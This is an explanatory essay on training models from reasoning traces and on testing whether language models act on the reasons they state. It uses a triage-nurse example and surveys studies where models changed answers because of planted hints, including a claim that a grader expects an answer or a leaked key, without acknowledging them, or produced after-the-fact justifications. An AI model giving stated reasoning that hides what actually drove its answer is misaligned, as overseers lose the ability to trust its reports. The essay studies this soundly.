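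The computational advantage also depends on the steps coming from a single way of reasoning. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers experts who always give the same answers but reach them by different steps. Learning can become intractable again with just two experts, even if every trace is labelled with the expert who produced it. This happens when it is too hard to learn which expert handles which cases. The learner can imitate each expert on that expert's own cases, but it can't tell which expert to imitate on a new one. Learning can also be intractable if the traces are an unlabelled random mixture, although the proof for this case needs more than two experts.

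A hospital can avoid both problems by assigning patients to nurses at random, labelling each note with the nurse's name, and training on one nurse's notes. Joshi, Magen and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for a learner that can request notes in small batches, each written by one expert, even if the expert changes from batch to batch.

### When the stated rule is not the one used

In all of this theory, the recorded steps are the ones that produced the answer. People's accounts of their own decisions are often less reliable. For example, the nurse might decide by forecasting but tick whichever sign the counting rule would pick out, because she learned in training to justify decisions that way.

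An engineer who trusts the earlier arithmetic records five patients. There is a 97% chance that at least one tick contradicts the forecasting rule, which leads the engineer to discard it even though the expert uses that rule. There is also a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that the two rules give the same decision for all five patients. In that case the counting rule fits every tick and every decision, and the engineer adopts a rule that is wrong about one patient in 20.

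More recordings do not necessarily help. Suppose the learner must choose between a program that counts and one that forecasts, each with ticks to match. Over many patients, the counting program conflicts only with the expert's decisions, in 5% of cases, and the forecasting program conflicts only with her ticks, in 50%. A learner that minimises the share of cases with any conflict picks the counting program, and does so more reliably with more data. If it had ignored the ticks, it would have picked the forecasting program and made every decision correctly.

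Altabaa and colleagues cover such cases in *CoT Information* with a second version of their measure, for recordings that no candidate fits perfectly. For every candidate whose answers are worse than the best available by at least ε, it measures how much worse that candidate fits the full record than the best-fitting candidate does. Here the counting program fits the full record best even though its decisions are 5 percentage points worse, so the measure is zero when ε is 5 percentage points. The sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the measure, so no amount of data guarantees a better result.

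A more flexible learner could also consider a third program, which produces the same ticks as the counting program but decides by forecasting. This program fits everything the nurse does, so with enough data the learner will find it. But its decisions differ from the counting program's in only 5% of cases, so telling the two apart takes 59 patients, and the ticks do not reduce that number.

The engineer can test this rule, like any stated rule, against the nurse's decisions, but the test needs the same 59 patients that the notes were supposed to make unnecessary. But the test patients don't need notes, so the hospital can use old records and still save the nurse time.

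Honest notes can break the assumptions too. Most of these theorems assume that the expert's rule is among the candidates and always gives the same steps for the same case. A real nurse might describe the same thought in two ways or leave out a step. Joshi, Magen and colleagues name missing steps as a problem for future work. Hanneke and colleagues point out that their model allows only one correct answer per question, whereas a theorem may have many valid proofs.

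### Patients unlike those in the records

The standard results also assume that new cases come from the same source as the recorded ones. When they don't, accurate notes can be even more useful. In the earlier example, the two rules disagree about one patient in 1,000 at the first hospital and one in 20 at the heart hospital. An engineer who has only decisions from the first hospital needs 2,995 patients for a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement. If the ticks are accurate and differ for half the patients there, five patients are still enough. The ticks on ordinary patients show which rule the nurse uses, and therefore what she would do with the unusual ones.

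For this situation, Altabaa and colleagues define a version of CoT information that measures how easily the old recordings rule out candidates that would do badly on the new cases. For finite automata, they show that states recorded on sufficiently long strings can identify the machine's behaviour on strings of any length, because the machine uses the same table of moves for longer strings.

The old recordings must cover every part of the rule that the new cases will need. Suppose a program forecasts as the nurse does but doesn't take beta-blockers into account. If nobody at the first hospital takes them, the program produces the same ticks and decisions as the nurse for every patient there. The CoT information for the heart hospital is then zero, and recording more patients at the first hospital would never distinguish the program from the nurse.

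A model also leaves its training conditions when it reasons for longer than the recorded examples. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial school-arithmetic problems whose written steps can be checked formally. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid steps nearly always went together. On problems that needed deeper reasoning, correct answers no longer reliably came with valid steps, even though the training traces were clean and followed a fixed format.

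*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, November 2026) analyses this kind of failure mathematically. The expert is gradient descent, which improves an estimate by repeated small corrections. Each task is to estimate D unknown numbers from L noisy examples, and the expert's trace shows its first K corrections. A simplified attention layer, the basic component of a language model, learns to predict each correction from the current estimate and the examples. It then has to continue for more than K steps on new tasks.

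When each task has more than D examples, the layer learns the correct procedure, and can continue it beyond the recorded length, once the number of training tasks M satisfies

M(K − 1) > D.

The condition comes from counting equations. The layer has D² adjustable numbers, and each useful recorded step gives D equations. The first step of a trace doesn't count because the estimate starts at zero, so that step contains no information about how the layer should use the estimate. With D = 100, the engineer needs just over 100 tasks if the traces have two steps, but just over 10 if they have eleven. Longer traces can therefore replace some of the variety in the tasks.

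Below the threshold, the layer can fail in two ways. It may never learn to correct errors in some directions. Those errors then build up by the same amount at every step, so the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. Or it may learn a wrong correction that enlarges the error at each step, as the clone with the reversed steering did, so the error grows exponentially.

If each task has fewer than D examples, the threshold rises to D²/L, and adding traces can increase the error before reducing it. With very few traces, the layer barely uses its current estimate, so its errors only add up. With more, it starts to use the estimate before it has learned the right correction, and the errors multiply. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same pattern when they trained less simplified attention layers. An engineer who gave up because a small batch of traces made long reasoning worse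 might have seen an improvement with slightly more.

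## Whether a policy acts on the reasons it states

Suppose the hospital has trained a program on the forecasting nurse's notes and decisions. For the woman who fell from the horse, the program writes "takes beta-blockers, so ignore the pulse; could be bleeding inside", and then sends her in. The note comes first, but the decision may not depend on it. There are three possibilities:

- The words cause the action. With a different note, the program would have acted differently.

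- A hidden cause produces both. Something inside the network registers the danger, and this leads separately to the note and to the decision.

- The words are made to fit the action. The network has settled on "now" before it writes anything, and the note justifies that choice.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the notes to predict what the program will decide about other patients, or who hopes the program has learned how the nurse decides.

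### Three programs with the same record

In the earlier example, the note caused the decision. The program mentioned this woman's beta-blockers with probability 0.8. It sent her in with probability 0.95 if it mentioned them and 0.1 if it didn't, so it sent her in 78% of the time overall.

Another program could have a hidden feature that switches on with probability 0.8. When it is on, the program mentions the beta-blockers and, separately, sends her in with probability 0.95. When it is off, the program doesn't mention them and sends her in with probability 0.1. Yet another program could decide first, choosing "now" with probability 0.78, and then mention the beta-blockers after 97% of its "now" decisions and 18% of its "wait" decisions.

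All three programs produce the same mix of notes and decisions, so they get the same log-likelihood on any recording. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) points out that different causal structures can lead to the same observations, and that interventions can tell them apart. Here an engineer could replace every note with "nothing unusual" and leave the form unchanged. The program that acts on its notes would then send the woman in 10% of the time, while the other two would still send her in 78% of the time. Telling those two apart is harder, because the engineer would have to change the decision inside the network and see whether the note changed to match.

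### Editing the steps

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, ran the editing test on language models. They replaced the written steps with random ones and checked whether accuracy fell. Separately, they kept the steps and added a false suggestion to the question, in the form "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-4, by now an old model, in per cent correct:

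| Task | Unaltered | Random steps | False suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 3-digit numbers | 81.6 | 4.0 | 84.8 |
| Adding 9-digit numbers | 99.8 | 99.4 | 82.6 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| Logical deduction (ProofWriter) | 70.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 |

GPT-4's answers to multiplication problems depended almost entirely on its reasoning steps. It hardly used its steps on addition problems, and a false suggestion changed many of its answers to them.

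Fu and colleagues also counted the tasks, out of six, on which a model's answers depended significantly on the steps and not on the suggestion. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct met this standard on three tasks. A model built from the same base and trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 also met it on three, although its average accuracy was higher, at 84% compared with 76%. DeepSeek-R1 itself and QwQ-32B, which both had reinforcement learning, each met it on five. Six tasks are too few to compare training methods precisely. But training on another model's reasoning is the method closest to the hospital's plan, and it improved accuracy without increasing the number of tasks on which the model met the standard.

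A model's stated reasoning can also match its internal concepts without affecting its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured how closely the concepts in a small model's stated reasoning matched its internal ones, and how much that reasoning affected its answer. On a set of easy science questions, the effect was above the median for 52% of the well-matched cases and 48% of the others. On school mathematics, the figures were 56% and 44%.

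Hu and Clune's Thought Cloning agent clearly depended on the thoughts it stated, since giving it better ones fixed most of its failures. Results for driving policies conflict.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 scenes from human drivers, with reasoning that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the path each driver took. When they replaced the decision in a model's own reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the planning score barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39. A model trained without reasoning scored 92.58, and one trained with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.92. But removing the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal lowered the score to 54.56. The models were mostly extrapolating the car's own motion, much as copycat clones repeat their last action. When the researchers mirrored the car's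 recorded sideways motion, the planned turn also reversed, but in every sample they inspected, the reasoning still correctly supported the original turn.

A year later, in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported what looks like the opposite. Their model, trained on data from the carmaker Li Auto, chose navigation commands such as left or right. Replacing its reasoning with a fixed, mismatched text cut its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 72.14% to 11.84%. Randomly reversing only the direction words in its own reasoning cut the score to 16.80%.

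On a second task, planning a path to a target, the mismatched text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The reasoning probably comes close to stating the command, so the model only has to copy a word, but it doesn't give the coordinates of a path. This would also explain Song and colleagues' result, which concerned paths. If this explanation is right, the editing test shows that the model acts on its stated conclusion, but not that it used the preceding reasons to reach it.

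Lin and colleagues also trained a version that chooses the command first and explains it afterwards, so the explanation cannot have caused the command. It scored 74.50%, compared with 73.49% without reasoning and 72.14% with reasoning first. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the success rate was 69.2% with reasoning afterwards, 62.0% without reasoning and 67.1% with reasoning first. As in the TacitVLA experiment, training on reasons improved policies that did not act on those reasons.

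### Cutting the steps short

A model that settles its answer early should give the same answer if someone interrupts its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. At many points in the reasoning, they made the model answer immediately, used a small network called a probe to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity, and had another language model look for an answer in the text so far.

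The results depended on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, forced answers and the probe were accurate almost from the start, well before the text indicated a choice. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed above 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and generally improved together.

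Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how the accuracy of the probe and the text reader changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the mismatch was smaller on the harder science questions but did not disappear.

Even on the recall questions, the text contained some information about the model's uncertainty. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking appeared in 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps when the probe was highly confident from beginning to end, and in 4.5% of steps in other responses. Their timing was less informative, because individual instances did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

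Smaller models' answers were harder to predict early on, which suggests that those models needed the written steps more. Together with GPT-4's results in arithmetic, this is fair evidence that stated steps are more dependable when the model can't do the task without them. A triage program's notes would then be least trustworthy for patients it can classify without them, and the nurse also has least to report about those patients.

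### Planting a cue

Another test adds a hint that changes the model's answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and counted only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

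Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the model's size. It also varied with the hint:

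| Hint | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 |

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, much higher than in the Anthropic study, and DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in that study. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

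The measured rate depends on the judge. A second method, which looked for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by one method and first by the other. A percentage from such a test therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the standard for counting a hint as acknowledged.

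How often models appear to mention a hint also depends on whether the judge reads their reasoning or their final answers. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

### Omission is not the same as falsehood

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object that stated reasoning can leave out a hint and still be accurate but incomplete. Any short description of a network's computation must omit some of it. A hint can also affect the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it.

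Suppose someone adds "the consultant thinks she can wait" to the woman's form. The program writes "normal pulse, walked in unaided" and makes her wait. To see what part the note played, the engineer can combine the old form with the new note, and the new form with the old note. If p(form, note) is the probability that the program makes her wait, then

direct effect = p(new form, old note) − p(old form, old note),

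indirect effect = p(old form, new note) − p(old form, old note).

Suppose the probability is 0.2 with the old form and old note, 0.3 if only the form changes, and 0.6 if only the note changes. The direct effect is then 0.1 and the indirect effect is 0.4, so most of the consultant's influence passes through a note that never mentions the consultant.

Zaman and Srivastava calculated the direct and indirect effects for reasoning that did not mention the hint. With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions. When the question's metadata revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which is consistent with the model settling on the answer and then justifying it.

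The models also answered each question many times. One model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference for the metadata hint. Counting any mention in 16 attempts is generous, since someone who reads a single note sees only one attempt.

The method for detecting mentions of the hint was poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Two other tests of whether the reasoning mattered were therefore repeated using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions were the same.

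Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving a cue out of the stated reasons doesn't prove that those reasons had no effect on the decision. But the woman's note would still mislead a reader about what would have changed the decision. The program wrote about her normal pulse because of the consultant's remark, and without the remark it might have written about the beta-blockers.

Incomplete reasons can still be useful evidence. Suppose a program mentions the consultant in 70% of the cases where the remark changed its decision (close to Young's average) and in 5% where it didn't. A mention then makes the odds that the remark mattered 14 times as high, while the lack of one only reduces them to about a third of what they were. Mayne and colleagues (2026), cited by Boppana and colleagues, found that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour.

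### Training on another maze's working

The tests described so far examine finished models. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, changed the training data instead. They trained language models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training text for each maze gave the steps of A*, a standard search method, and then the route. The steps list every square the search considers, with the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left, so a program can check each line.

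Some of the models trained on the same mazes and correct routes, but with each maze paired with the working for a different maze. The table gives the percentage of new mazes for which each model found a legal route. Each model trained on 500,000 examples and was tested on the same kind of maze.

| Training text | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Route only | 10.0 | – |
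| Correct working, then route | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| Another maze's working, then route | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The models trained on mismatched working never wrote valid working for the maze they were solving. They still did better than the models trained on correct working, and in mazes without loops they did far better than the model trained only on routes. Writing a long text before the route gives a model more computation, which may explain much of the advantage over the routes-only model. The content of the working can't explain that advantage, because it described a different maze.

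In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of mismatched examples. A small share lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistent training text matters more than correct intermediate steps.

The models trained on correct working didn't always write valid steps either. In mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct routes came with valid working. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 16.2% of routes were correct, and about half of those came with valid working. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes raised accuracy on the random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct routes with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

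These results show that better performance after training on an expert's steps is not evidence that the model uses them. They don't prove that the models trained on correct working ignored it. To test that, an engineer would have to edit the working and see whether the route changed. Procedure cloning avoids this doubt because the network has to make the move marked on its own search grid, whereas a model that writes working and then a route can produce a route that doesn't follow from the working.

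### The nurse's words without her method

A program could match the nurse's notes and decisions on every test patient without deciding as she does. It might decide by counting warning signs, and write forecasts in its notes only because the notes in its training data are forecasts. Hoffman's warning about paramorphic models applies to the notes too, since they are another output for the program to reproduce.

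The hospital can look for this by changing "takes beta-blockers" to "no medication" in the program's note, leaving the form alone, and seeing whether the decision changes. It could also change the form and see whether the note and the decision change accordingly. Each edit tests one link for one kind of patient, and a note that contradicts the form may make the program behave in ways it never would with its own notes.

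A program that acts on its notes may still decide differently from the nurse, because her notes may not describe how she decides. When she decided by forecasting but ticked signs as if she were counting them, only the program that ignored its own ticks matched all her decisions. The hospital therefore needs separate evidence about how the nurse decides before it can know which result to hope for from the editing test.
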